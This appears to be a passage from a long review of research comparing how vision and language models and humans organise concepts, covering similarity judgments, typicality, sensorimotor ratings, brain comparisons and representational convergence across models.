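1. They froze a large SigLIP model and fitted a linear map from its embeddings to the THINGS judgments, including an estimate of how uncertain people were about each triplet. This model, the teacher, matched people on 61.7% of THINGS triplets, up from 44.24%.
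2. They sorted ImageNet's photographs into 500 clusters according to the teacher's embeddings. They then drew ten million triplets, each with two photographs from one cluster and one from another, and recorded the probability the teacher gave to each of the three possible answers. They called the result AligNet.
3. They trained other networks, the students, to reproduce those probabilities, with a penalty for moving their weights far from where they started.

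Every student came closer to people. The Levels results, as ranges over the models tested, were:

| Triplet | Before | After | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three broadly different things | 36.09–57.38% | 65.70–68.56% | 61.92% |
| Three pictures from one category | 46.04–62.92% | 58.93–62.92% | 65.92% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70.37–93.67% | up to 93.24% | 89.21% |

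Some models score higher than the rate of agreement between people because they were scored against the majority answer. For example, if 75% of people chose one picture and 25% chose another, two people picked at random would agree 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), while a model that always chose the majority's picture would score 100%.

After retraining, the student models' uncertainty also matched people's more closely. On the broadest triplets, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and the time people took to answer rose from at most 0.184 to about 0.5. In one ImageNet classifier's representations, lizards were close to some plants and fruits with similar texture, colour or background before retraining, and close to other animals afterwards.

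Only part of this improvement came from human judgments. In a control experiment, Muttenthaler and colleagues repeated the procedure with a teacher that had not been corrected with the THINGS judgments. For ViT-B, a smaller ImageNet classifier, agreement on THINGS still rose from 34.92% to 47.47%, compared with 60.45% for the full method, so about half of its gain came from copying a better network. DINOv2's improvement did depend on the human data. Copying the uncorrected teacher lowered its score slightly, from 51.24% to 49.49%, while the full method raised it to 62.13%.

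Retraining also helped the networks learn from just one labelled example of each class. They improved in 32 of 40 comparisons, and DINOv2's accuracy at recognising pet breeds rose 2.7-fold. All the networks did better on tests where the examples of a category differ from those in training, such as new kinds of animal. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that models tend to get wrong, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. At least for these tasks, the way humans arrange categories provided helpful information missing from the networks' ordinary training.

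Models that match human similarity judgments more closely do not always perform better. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, cites work in which better object-recognition models often matched those judgments less well. It also describes a U-shaped relationship, in which models either very similar to people or very different from them learned better from few examples than models in between. Muttenthaler and colleagues do not think a perfect match is always desirable, because human judgments contain errors and contradictions and may differ between cultures.

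### The same choice for different reasons

An agreement score doesn't show which properties produced the agreement. To identify them, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, recorded 20 million odd-one-out choices by VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier, as if it were a participant. They fitted the same kind of statistical model to these choices and to the human ones, which produced 70 dimensions for the network and 68 for people.

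Two raters looked at the pictures that scored highest on each dimension, without knowing whether the dimension came from people or a network. They judged whether it was visual (such as "round" or "green"), semantic (such as "food"), mixed or unclear. Semantic dimensions clearly dominated for people. The network had many more visual and mixed dimensions, as did the four other networks in the study. CLIP, which learned from pictures with captions, also leaned towards visual properties, but less strongly.

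RSA gave a moderate correlation of 0.55 between VGG-16 and people. Some dimensions matched much better, at up to 0.80, but even well-matched dimensions could differ in what they covered. One of the network's dimensions seemed to represent animals, judging by its highest-scoring pictures, but cages and mesh also scored high on it, and some pictures of animals scored very low. A researcher who looked only at the top pictures would have mislabeled it, the mistake Hewitt and colleagues warned about with the "sentiment neuron".

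Mahner and colleagues then removed one dimension at a time to see how much each choice depended on it. For example, suppose the tapir and the sheep have a similarity of 3, and each has a similarity of 1 to the cake. The formula gives a probability of 0.79 that the cake is the odd one out. If the "animal" dimension contributes 2 of the 3 points, removing it lowers the probability to 0.33, the same as guessing at random. If "brown" contributes 0.5, removing it lowers the probability only to 0.69. So this choice depends mainly on the tapir and the sheep being animals.

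Across ten million triplets, the most important dimension was usually semantic for people and more often visual or mixed for the network. In a sizeable fraction of cases, people and the network made the same choice based on quite different dimensions. This supports claim (b) in a way that an accuracy score could not, but it concerns only judgments of similarity. Mahner and colleagues point out that people may also rely mostly on visual properties when recognising an object, and turn to meaning when asked to compare.

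### Changing only the number of classes

Networks such as DINOv2 and ViT-L differ in both their training images and their objectives, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the objective. Mehta and Bonner (2026) came much closer in *An extremely coarse feedback signal is sufficient for learning human-aligned visual representations*. They trained networks from random weights on the same ImageNet photographs, with the same architecture and training settings. The networks differed only in their labels and the number of outputs those labels required. Some learned the usual 1,000 classes, and the others learned 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 broad ones.

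Mehta and Bonner derived the broad labels from the embeddings of an existing network, which they call the source. They calculated the principal components of these embeddings and split the pictures at the median of each. The first component is the direction along which the pictures are most spread out, and each later one is the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to those before it. Splitting on the first component gives two classes, adding the second gives four, and n components give 2ⁿ. With three components, a picture above the median on the first, below it on the second and above it on the third has the code 101, one of eight. When the source was CLIP, the first component separated natural objects from manufactured ones. With eight classes, each contained between about 94,000 and 221,000 pictures.

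The new networks received only these labels and none of the source's weights. Their main architecture resembled AlexNet, a fairly simple convolutional network from 2012. They were then compared, using RSA, with the 66-number descriptions of the THINGS objects. On a set of 380 objects, the network trained on eight CLIP-derived classes had a correlation of 0.576 with people, compared with 0.392 for the network trained on 1,000 classes. The eight-class network was closer to people for 82% of all 1,854 objects. Even networks trained on broad classes with only about 10,000 pictures matched people better than the 1,000-class network trained on the full set.

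The training loss may explain this. With 1,000 classes, it doesn't reward a network for representing different dog breeds similarly. With eight classes, most dogs share the same correct label, and teapots usually have a different one. Mehta and Bonner found that their broadly trained networks, like people, clearly separated animals, food and vehicles, although these groups were not the training classes. The groups were more mixed in the 1,000-class networks.

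The eight-class network also scored higher than every ready-made network tested, including CLIP and DINOv3, which were trained on far more data. Mehta and Bonner did not test whether these differences were statistically significant, and did not include a network retrained on human judgments. Training on eight classes also produced higher scores than training on 1,000 in ResNet-50, ConvNeXt and a vision transformer, each trained once per condition.

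The comparison with brains used recordings from the visual cortex of macaques and brain scans of eight people looking at photographs. In the higher visual areas of both species, networks trained on eight classes did as well as the network trained on 1,000. When Mehta and Bonner instead used the networks' activations to predict the human brain responses, eight classes came close to the 1,000-class network's score and 32 matched it. Two classes were enough in early visual areas, but this means little because training hardly mattered there. In the first visual area of the macaques, an untrained network scored best.

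These results confirm that changing a network's training objective can move it towards or away from human groupings even when the images stay the same. The scores don't measure the loss of finer distinctions, because comparisons among the THINGS objects mostly involve very different things and so favour a network that gets the broad divisions right. Training on eight classes does little to teach a network the difference between a spaniel and a terrier, which people can learn without forgetting that both are dogs.

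### Human knowledge in the labels

One objection is that the eight labels per picture set only look simple. CLIP learned from captions that people wrote, and AlexNet from ImageNet's human labels, so either could pass on human concepts through its principal components. Mehta and Bonner accept part of this objection, noting that three yes-or-no splits limit how much information a label gives the new network about each picture, but not how much knowledge went into choosing the splits.

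In one alternative, the splits came from raw pixels. The resulting classes reflected colour and brightness in small versions of the pictures, and networks trained on them were much less like brains than the other networks were. Broad classes are therefore not enough unless they reflect something about the content of the pictures.

Labels from DINOv3 test the objection better because DINOv3 learned from images without captions or class labels. With eight or more DINOv3-derived classes, the new networks matched human similarity judgments significantly better than the 1,000-class network did. With two or four classes, the difference was not significant. Networks trained on DINOv3-derived classes also matched the human brain scans as well as the 1,000-class network did. The effect therefore does not require human words, although they may help when there are very few classes.

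Classes taken directly from a human taxonomy did worse when there were few of them. Mehta and Bonner replaced each ImageNet category with a broader term from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy. Networks trained on these labels matched human similarity judgments better than the 1,000-class network only with 10 or more classes, and matched brain scans better only with 57. This suggests that the benefit did not come simply from human categories carrying over into the labels. If it had, WordNet's labels would probably have worked at least as well as labels from a network trained without text.

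Human choices still influence the results even with DINOv3, because people took the photographs, usually of things they found worth photographing, and others chose the ImageNet categories that determined which pictures to collect. The results fit a modest version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, in which a learner can find the main divisions among such pictures without language. They don't show that a learner with other senses or interests would find the same divisions in an unselected stream of images.

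### Flexible tasks and changing contexts

People use the same knowledge for many purposes. An apple can be something red, something to eat or an arbitrary token in a game. Demircan, Binz and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations* that this need for flexibility shapes human similarity judgments. They trained a model on thousands of small tasks. In each task, the model had to work out a hidden rule, such as "small animals", from a short sequence of pictures and answers. The training also produced a linear map of the embeddings from an existing vision network.

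For all four vision networks in the study, the mapped embeddings predicted THINGS choices better than the originals did, although the training used no human judgments. A control model that learned the same tasks with a separate fixed output for each one, and so never had to work out a new rule, usually did worse. The demands of the training therefore matter as well as the concepts it contains. But those concepts still came from CLIP, through a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few items from a long learned list. The objection about human knowledge applies here too, and Demircan and colleagues have no equivalent of the DINOv3 test. When they took the tasks from an earlier layer of CLIP, which mainly tracks textures and parts of objects, most of the benefit disappeared.

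A fixed table of similarities also leaves out the effect of context. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) studied judgments that people made with another picture in view. In one example, the choices are a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. The cart resembles the canoe because both are vehicles, and it resembles the dog because both pictures contain an animal. With a deer in view, people reject the canoe as the odd one out.

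A model can reproduce this by changing how much weight it gives each feature according to the context picture. Suppose it describes each picture by two numbers, for "animal" and "vehicle", with the dog at (1, 0), the canoe at (0, 1) and the cart at (0.6, 0.8). The cart's similarity is then 0.6 to the dog and 0.8 to the canoe, so the dog is the odd one out. If the model doubles the weight of "animal" when the context picture is the deer, the cart's similarity to the dog rises to 1.2 and the canoe becomes the odd one out. Born and colleagues trained a small network to choose such weights from the context picture. This improved accuracy by up to 15% over a similar model that ignored context, and it helped even with networks already retrained on AligNet. Some of the remaining gap between people and models may therefore arise because the models use one fixed arrangement of pictures, while people's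 judgments shift with context.

Moving a general-purpose model towards human judgments can also affect its other abilities. E, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, trained chatbots that accept images to give both the human choice and a reason for it. For each triplet, they removed the 66 human dimensions one at a time to find the most influential, then had a language model turn it into a written explanation. After training, an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL matched people on 56.99% of new triplets, compared with 52.28% when the original model reasoned step by step. Simply naming the relevant dimension in the prompt lowered agreement from 53.37% to 49.01% in a 4-billion-parameter version.

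The effects on general ability were mixed. All three sizes of the model improved on MMMU, a test of questions from many academic subjects, perhaps partly because E and colleagues had mixed general training data with the similarity judgments. But they all got worse on MMBench, a broad test of understanding images. The 8-billion-parameter model lost only 0.05 percentage points, but the largest, with 30 billion parameters, fell from 87.44% to 83.86%. The largest model's agreement with people was less than a point higher than with step-by-step reasoning, at 56.21% compared with 55.38%.

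## Word categories in language models

A language model's training text contains many mentions of robins and penguins, but few statements about which is the better example of a bird. To test whether a model has learned such distinctions, researchers can use the word lists that Rosch and other psychologists gave to people.

Shani, LeCun and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, digitised three classic studies from the 1970s, two by Rosch and one by Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg. Together, the studies contain human typicality ratings for 1,049 items in 34 categories. The researchers compared these ratings with embeddings from more than 40 models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. They could not include the strongest commercial models because their owners do not let outsiders read the activations.

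### Broad categories and typicality

Shani and colleagues took each word's embedding from the input layer, where it is the same in every sentence, and from each later layer, after the model had processed a neutral sentence such as "This is a robin." They then sorted the embeddings into as many groups as there were human categories, using k-means, which looks for groups whose members lie close to a common centre. They compared these groups with the human categories using adjusted mutual information, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for a match no better than chance.

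The score at each model's best layer was about 0.55. BERT-large, a 2018 model with only 340 million parameters, reached 0.60. Model size made no consistent difference in English. BERT learned by filling in words missing from the middle of a text, whereas the models behind chatbots learn to predict the next word. Shani and colleagues also compared model families with similar training data, and models of BERT's general type still did better. The training objective may be part of the reason, but the architectures differ too.

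The figures for the input layer are less clear, because the paper's text gives an average of about 0.45 but its detailed table lists much lower scores, at most 0.27 for BERT-large and below 0.04 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The agreement at the best layer is the more reliable result.

For typicality, the researchers measured the cosine similarity (how closely two embeddings point in the same direction) between each item and the name of its category. If "robin" is closer to "bird" than "penguin" is, the model agrees with people about that pair. These are the rank correlations with human typicality for the largest of the three studies, which has 552 items:

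| Model | Input layer | Layer with the best categories |
|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec (2013) | 0.35 | (has only one layer of embeddings) |
| BERT-large | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion parameters | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.16 | 0.02 |

Most of the large models scored below 0.2 on all three studies. Word2Vec, which learned one fixed embedding per word from the words around it, did better than any of them. Text evidently carries some information about typicality, and a simple objective can extract it. Word2Vec may have done better because it can store what it learns about a word only in that word's embedding, while a large model's input embedding is just the starting point for dozens of layers.

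Another possible cause is the way models split words. Llama's vocabulary breaks the average item into 2.2 pieces, and the average of those pieces' embeddings may carry little information about the whole word. Splitting can't be the full explanation, because Gemma splits words no more often than BERT does and still scores lower.

*Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) found the same weakness with a different measure. It repeated the tests with the features that sparse autoencoders find in a model's activations, counting two words as similar if both activated many of the same features. In the main model, a small version of Gemma 3, the correlation with typicality was close to zero within most categories, and the features recovered the categories no better than the ordinary activations did. All these tests rely on a single number for the similarity of two words, which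 mixes everything the activations carry, including grammar and how common a word is. They show that typicality has little influence on that number, but a probe might still find it in the activations.

### A formula for compression and meaning

Shani and colleagues drew a larger conclusion from a second analysis. As *From Tokens to Thoughts* puts it in the version for the 2026 ICLR conference, models "aggressively compress", while people keep "inefficient" representations that preserve nuance. The argument rests on a score for any way of sorting n items into groups:

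L = complexity + β × spread,

complexity = log₂ n − (1/n) Σ n_c log₂ n_c,

spread = (1/n) Σ n_c σ_c².

Here n_c is the number of items in group c, σ_c² is the average squared distance of their embeddings from the group's centre, and β sets how much the spread counts. The researchers used β = 1. A lower L means a better balance between having few groups and keeping each group tight.

The complexity term is the number of bits that an item's group label carries. For eight items in two groups of four, it is

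log₂ 8 − (1/8)(4 log₂ 4 + 4 log₂ 4) = 3 − 2 = 1 bit,

which makes sense, since one yes-or-no answer is enough to name the group. A single group of eight has a complexity of 0 bits, and eight groups of one have 3 bits. The spread term pulls the other way. It is zero when every item has its own group and largest when all the items share one.

Groups that k-means found in a model's embeddings always scored lower than the human categories. Shani and colleagues take this to mean that models favour statistical efficiency and people favour richness of meaning. But they measured the spread of the human categories in the model's own embedding space, which nearly guarantees the result.

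Suppose a model's embeddings place four animals along a line, with the robin at 0, the flying fish at 1, the penguin at 3 and the trout at 4. People group the robin with the penguin and the flying fish with the trout. Each animal is then 1.5 from the centre of its group, so the spread is 1.5 squared, or 2.25. K-means groups the robin with the flying fish and the penguin with the trout, which gives a spread of 0.25. Both groupings have a complexity of 1 bit, and adding the spread gives an L of 3.25 for people's grouping and 1.25 for the model's. If the positions came from human judgments instead, the robin might be at 0, the penguin at 1, the flying fish at 3 and the trout at 4. The same two groupings would then swap scores, and people's grouping would appear more efficient.

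K-means searches for the grouping with the least spread in the space it is given. The human categories were never fitted to that space, so their higher spread shows that the two groupings differ, as the score of 0.55 already had, but not how people trade compression against meaning. A fairer test would also score both groupings in a space built from human judgments, or check whether the human categories do any worse than groups fitted to another model.

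The complexity term also has a problem: for a fixed number of groups, it is highest when the groups are equal in size. Splitting eight items into seven and one gives 0.54 bits, compared with 1 bit for two groups of four. In the classic studies, the psychologists decided how many birds and how many pieces of furniture to include, so the complexity of the "human" categories partly reflects those choices.

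There is also evidence that people compress. Noga Zaslavsky and colleagues reported in 2018 that languages divide up colours in a way that comes close to the best possible balance between a simple vocabulary and an informative one. *Evolution and Compression in LLMs* (Imel and Zaslavsky, 2026) found that human-like categories can emerge in language models through the same kind of compression, although some leading models ended up with simpler systems than people use.

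Shani and colleagues describe their measures as one approach among many and report that L has no significant correlation with performance on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (r = −0.20 across 13 models). Their comparison of categories and typicality is the part of the paper that holds up.

### Human-like choices from the same kind of model

Changde Du and colleagues reached a much more favourable verdict in 2025. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) summarises their study, which used the odd-one-out task and the 1,854 THINGS objects, with ChatGPT-3.5 and an early version of Gemini that accepts images in place of the human participants. From about 4.7 million judgments, Du and colleagues derived 66 dimensions for each group. The models' dimensions were easy to interpret. Some were about meaning, such as being related to animals, and others were about appearance,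 such as having a fine-grained pattern. The models' dimensions aligned well with the human ones and with activity in brain regions that respond strongly to faces and to places.

Shani and colleagues may have reached a different result from Du and colleagues because they studied embeddings rather than answers. A model could hold information that only slightly affects the similarity of its embeddings, but use it fully when a question requires it. This probably explains part of the difference, but embeddings can also do well at the same task. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) used internal representations from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 to predict human odd-one-out choices. The predictions matched human choices well, but fell short of 67.7%, the ceiling set by how often people agree with each other.

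A simpler explanation is that the two studies tested different distinctions. Random THINGS triplets mostly test broad distinctions, such as whether a fox belongs with a cat or a canoe. Shani and colleagues also found good agreement on broad distinctions, but poor agreement on differences within a category, such as the one between robins and penguins.

How closely a language model's answers match people's also depends on the task. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) estimated the similarities among a set of concepts from lists of features, choices among three items, and direct ratings of pairs. People's answers gave much the same structure in all three tasks. For the language models of the time, the structure from feature lists accounted for 89% of the variance in human pairwise ratings. The structure from the models' pairwise ratings accounted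 for only 51% of that variance, and for 14% of the variance in people's choices among three items. A researcher who used only one of these tasks could have concluded that the models were very similar to people or very different, depending on the task.

### Sensory and motor properties of words

If the octopus argument is right, a model trained on text should fall short on what things are like to see, touch or use. Xu, Peng and colleagues tested this in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (2025), using about 4,442 English words. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4, and Google's PaLM and Gemini rate each word on 18 properties that people had already rated. Seven properties, such as how pleasant or exciting the word is, were not about a particular sense or movement. Six were about how far people experience the thing through a given sense, and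 five were about how far they experience it through actions of a given body part, such as the foot or hand.

At first the models replied that they had no body and could not experience anything, so the researchers reworded the questions to ask about humans. The ratings therefore measure how well a model can estimate human experience.

GPT-3.5's ratings of pleasantness correlated with people's at 0.90, and GPT-4's at 0.93. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports much lower correlations for actions of the foot and leg, at 0.38 for GPT-3.5 and 0.58 for GPT-4. Xu and colleagues also checked whether a model agreed with individual people as closely as those people agreed with one another. They treated each pairing of a model with a property as one case, and found no sign that the model did worse in 16 of 28 cases for the general properties,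 4 of 24 for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement. All six of those sensory and movement cases involved GPT-4.

GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text. GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 was greatest on properties that correlate with vision in the human ratings. On vision itself, GPT-4's ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with people's, compared with 0.27 for GPT-3.5. The strength of a property's association with vision explained 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement, and 26% in the comparison of Gemini with PaLM. Xu and colleagues suggest that training on images brought the models closer to human concepts, but acknowledge that the companies disclose too little to isolate the effect of images. They also report that DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, performed about as well as GPT-4, which suggests that better training on text can produce much of the same gain.

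Language and sensory experience are also hard to separate. In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, a commentary on the study, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) ask how much sensory experience language already encodes. It may encode a good deal. In recent work described in *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, further training on some of the human sensory and motor ratings substantially improved a model's ratings. If the improvement extends to words outside that training, the model probably already had much of the relevant information and needed to learn how to turn it into a rating. The gap that Xu and colleagues found in models from 2023 is real, but it may exist partly because the models did not fully use the information in text.

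### Who did what to whom

"The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words, so a system that represents a sentence as the average of its word embeddings cannot distinguish them. *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations* (Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki, 2026, *eLife*) examines whether language models represent sentences more like this average or more like the human brain does.

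The researchers wrote 108 sentences in six sets, using similar words within each set. One set starts from "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director." Some variants add detail, such as making the equipment awkward to carry, without changing the basic event. Others swap the roles, so that the director brings the cameraman to the equipment. Thirty people read every sentence four times in a brain scanner. The researchers used representational similarity analysis (RSA) to check whether pairs of sentences that were similar in a model also produced similar activity in the brain's language areas.

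Across all 5,778 pairs of sentences, every model had a positive correlation with the brain, and averaging the words did about as well as the language models. Most of these pairs come from different sets, so vocabulary alone separates them. The 918 pairs within the sets are the real test, and there the average correlations were:

| Method | Correlation with brain activity |
|---|---|
| Average of the word embeddings | −0.204 |
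| Language models (average of five) | −0.045 |
| Graph of the sentence's meaning | 0.047 |
| Separate embedding for each role | 0.070 |

Averaging words gives a correlation below zero because it treats a sentence with swapped roles as nearly identical to the original, and a sentence with added detail as more different. The brain data tend to show the opposite pattern. The language models had the same problem to a lesser degree. The two methods that represent roles explicitly did better, though their correlations were still small.

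This controls for a weakness in earlier comparisons. *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity* had already found that word meanings account for most of the match between models and the brain's language areas, so a good score on ordinary sentences is weak evidence of how a model handles sentence structure.

People also rated how similar the sentences were, and within the sets their ratings barely correlated with the brain data. A model's low score on the same test is therefore weak evidence that it misrepresents meaning. The most successful method used GPT-4 to label each word's role, so a language model can work out who brought what to whom when the task requires it. The problem Fodor and colleagues found is that roles have too little weight when a model's activations are reduced to a single embedding for the sentence.

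### Rating words and describing them freely

Most of these comparisons change the model, the words, and whether the data are activations or answers all at once. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) kept the models the same and changed the question. Their 21 models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, commercial models of the kind that Shani and colleagues had to leave out.

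In the first task, the models rated 751 nouns on 14 properties, including colour, emotion and movement. The best model's ratings had an average correlation of 0.76 with people's, against an estimated maximum of 0.89, and larger models did better. In the second task, the models listed four related properties or situations for each of 293 abstract nouns, such as "justice". The researchers sorted the replies into four types: sensory and motor, emotions and inner states, social, and associations with other words. They then checked whether the words that drew a given type of reply from people drew the same type from the models.

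No model had an average correlation with people above 0.37, although two groups of people would reach about 0.97 with each other. Larger models were not reliably better. All the models gave more word associations than people do, and fewer emotions and inner states. For example, people asked about art may mention awe or a favourite concert, while a model is more likely to give a related word.

This difference is harder to attribute to method than the others. It appears in all 21 models, which come from several developers, and the best of them came much closer to people when they only had to rate words. A language model sorted the replies, but when people re-sorted those of three leading models, the average correlation changed by only 0.014. The original participants had responded to German words and the models to English translations, which may have lowered the scores a little. However, a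 second experiment with different words and a different set of types gave nearly the same result, with a best score of 0.33 against 0.91 for people. It remains possible that the later training of chatbots encourages replies that read like dictionary entries, which would make the gap a matter of style more than of concepts.

Chlapanis and colleagues also examined the internal features of several Gemma models and found some that tracked sensory, emotional and social content. When they strengthened one of these features, the model listed more properties of the matching type. The models therefore had the information and could use it, but unless prompted for it, they gave it less weight than people do. Similarly, a linear map could bring out human groupings already present in the vision networks' embeddings.

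## Whether models converge with one another and with brains

If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right and the world itself favours certain concepts, networks with different designs and training data should come to represent things in similar ways, and more capable networks should be more alike. Researchers can test this prediction without human judgments. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that networks are converging in this way. The name comes from Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of things. Here pictures and text are the shadows, and networks trained on either are supposed to converge on one statistical model of the reality behind both.

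Their reasons concern what happens as training scales up. Each extra task or training example rules out some representations, so fewer will work for a network that must do many things. A larger network is more likely to come close to the best representation, if there is one. Training also tends to find simple solutions, which would keep large networks from each settling on a different complicated one. Any of these could be the "further cause" in the fourth step of the argument from objectives.

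### A proof for an idealised world

Huh and colleagues prove convergence for a simple case. A contrastive learner is a network that learns to tell whether two observations occurred close together in time or came from unrelated moments. With enough data, the dot product of its embeddings for observations a and b approaches, up to a constant, their pointwise mutual information:

PMI(a, b) = ln [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))].

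Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more often a and b occur together than they would by chance. Suppose a dog is present in 10% of moments, a lead in 10%, and both in 5%. Their PMI is ln(0.05/0.01) = 1.61. If a text records every dog and every lead, the two words have the same PMI as the two things, so a network trained on the text and one trained on pictures learn the same similarities.

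The proof requires observations to match events one to one. Ordinary writing doesn't meet this requirement, because people leave out what readers expect. Suppose writers mention the lead in only a fifth of the moments when a dog is also present, but always mention it otherwise. The word "lead" then appears in 6% of moments, and both words in 1%. Their PMI falls to ln(0.01/0.006) = 0.51, and the two networks no longer agree.

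Huh and colleagues accept this limit, and add that no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". They also found that more detailed captions brought language models closer to vision models, as the proof would suggest. Colour is a favourable case, since the colours that occur together in photographs and the colour words that occur together in text both produced roughly the arrangement of colours that people perceive.

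Ramidi and Scharp object that a "statistical model of reality" is not a representation, so representations cannot converge to it. The idealised case partly answers this objection because a network's similarities can match a table of PMI values. Nobody has specified the end point so exactly for real networks.

### Counting shared neighbours

To measure agreement, Huh and colleagues list each item's k nearest neighbours in both networks, work out what fraction of the two lists is the same, and average this over all items. For example, let a vision network place pictures of five things along a line, with the cat at 0, the dog at 1, the fox at 3, the bus at 8 and the van at 10. A language network places their captions differently, with the cat at 0, the dog at 1, the van at 4, the bus at 6 and the fox at 9. With k = 2, the lists are:

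| Item | Neighbours in the vision network | Neighbours in the language network | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | dog, fox | dog, van | 1 |
| Dog | cat, fox | cat, van | 1 |
| Fox | dog, cat | bus, van | 0 |
| Bus | van, fox | van, fox | 2 |
| Van | bus, fox | bus, dog | 1 |

The networks share 5 of 10 neighbours, a score of 0.5, which is no better than chance. Each item has only four possible neighbours, so two random lists of two would share half their members on average. With n items and lists of k neighbours, the score expected by chance is k/(n − 1).

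Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those which solved more of a varied set of visual tasks also agreed more with one another. They then compared vision models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. Language models that predicted text better agreed more with the vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16. With 1,024 pictures and k = 10, chance is 10/1,023, or about 0.01, so the highest score is well above chance but still means fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten on average. Agreement also depended on the training objective. CLIP, which learned from pictures with captions, agreed less with language models after further training to classify ImageNet photographs.

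### Neighbours, layout and distance

A raw score can also rise for reasons unrelated to what the networks have learned. Many studies use centred kernel alignment (CKA), which, like RSA, compares the pairwise similarities between items in one network with those in another. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) points out that for a fixed number of items, even unrelated embeddings get higher CKA scores as they gain dimensions, and larger networks usually have embeddings with more dimensions. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Networks with 24 and 32 layers allow 768 comparisons, and deeper networks allow more, so the best score may be high by chance.

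Gröger and colleagues corrected for both problems by shuffling the captions so they no longer matched their pictures, then repeating the whole analysis, including the choice of the best layers. They counted only the part of each real score above the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores. Across 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation between shared neighbours and ability stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks are converging on which items are close to each other, but that there is little evidence of convergence in the overall layout.

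*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) disputes the second part. CKA depends on exact similarities while the neighbour score ignores them, so the contrast might be about distances rather than local and global structure. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that also ignores distances. For each network, the measure joins all the items into a single tree with the shortest total length, then counts the links that the two networks' trees share. In the five-item example, the vision network's tree links cat–dog, dog–fox, fox–bus and bus–van. The language network's tree links cat–dog, dog–van, van–bus and bus–fox, so the trees share three of their four links.

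On the same 204 pairs, the overlap between trees was always above chance, generally rose with the models' size, and correlated closely with the neighbour score (rank correlation 0.968). You et al. then gave each shared link less weight the more its length differed between the networks. When a 10% difference cut a link's weight to 0.39, the neighbour score fell to 39.2% of its original value and the tree score to 34.9%. Stricter settings also made the rise with model size less steep.

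However, the tree captures less global structure than it appears to, because a shortest tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of it. The near-perfect correlation with the neighbour score is therefore unsurprising, and Gröger and colleagues' narrower conclusion is safer. Both papers agree that exact distances converge much less. This matters for human concepts because typicality is a matter of degree. Two networks could both place penguins among the birds but at different distances from robins.

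There is less evidence of convergence beyond pictures and captions. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) reports that networks that learn to predict how a scene will change converge to some extent, with limits that depend on their architecture.

### Language models answering the same questions

Shuffling removes chance agreement between two networks, but not agreement that arises because they receive the same input. Usama and Chang (2026) show in *Convergence Without Understanding* how large this input-driven agreement can be. They gave 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness to 16 language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found the first layer where a probe could predict better than chance whether the model's answer would be correct. They then compared the models with one another, treating the layers before and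 after this point separately. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before it and 0.274 after it.

Usama and Chang also compared networks with random weights, which had a CKA of 0.864 with one another, against 0.612 for trained models. They did not apply Gröger's correction, and their embeddings had many dimensions relative to the number of problems, so all these figures are probably too high. But untrained networks also had the higher neighbour score, at 0.592 against 0.435 for trained ones, and chance is below 0.01. Untrained networks probably agree more because they still mix together the words they receive, so questions with similar wording end up close together in any such network. Training then makes the networks less alike as each develops its own way of getting from question to answer. The high agreement in early layers is therefore weak evidence that the models have learned the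 same things about the world.

Models agreed more on the problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on those that most got right (0.830). Mathematics was the exception, with 0.76 for hard problems and 0.89 for easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed must use similar ones, while questions about science or common sense can be answered in several ways. Huh and colleagues make the same argument about constraints, which implies that convergence should vary by subject. This explanation remains a guess until somebody tests it on other subjects with few correct methods, such as formal logic.

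### Shared and model-specific dimensions

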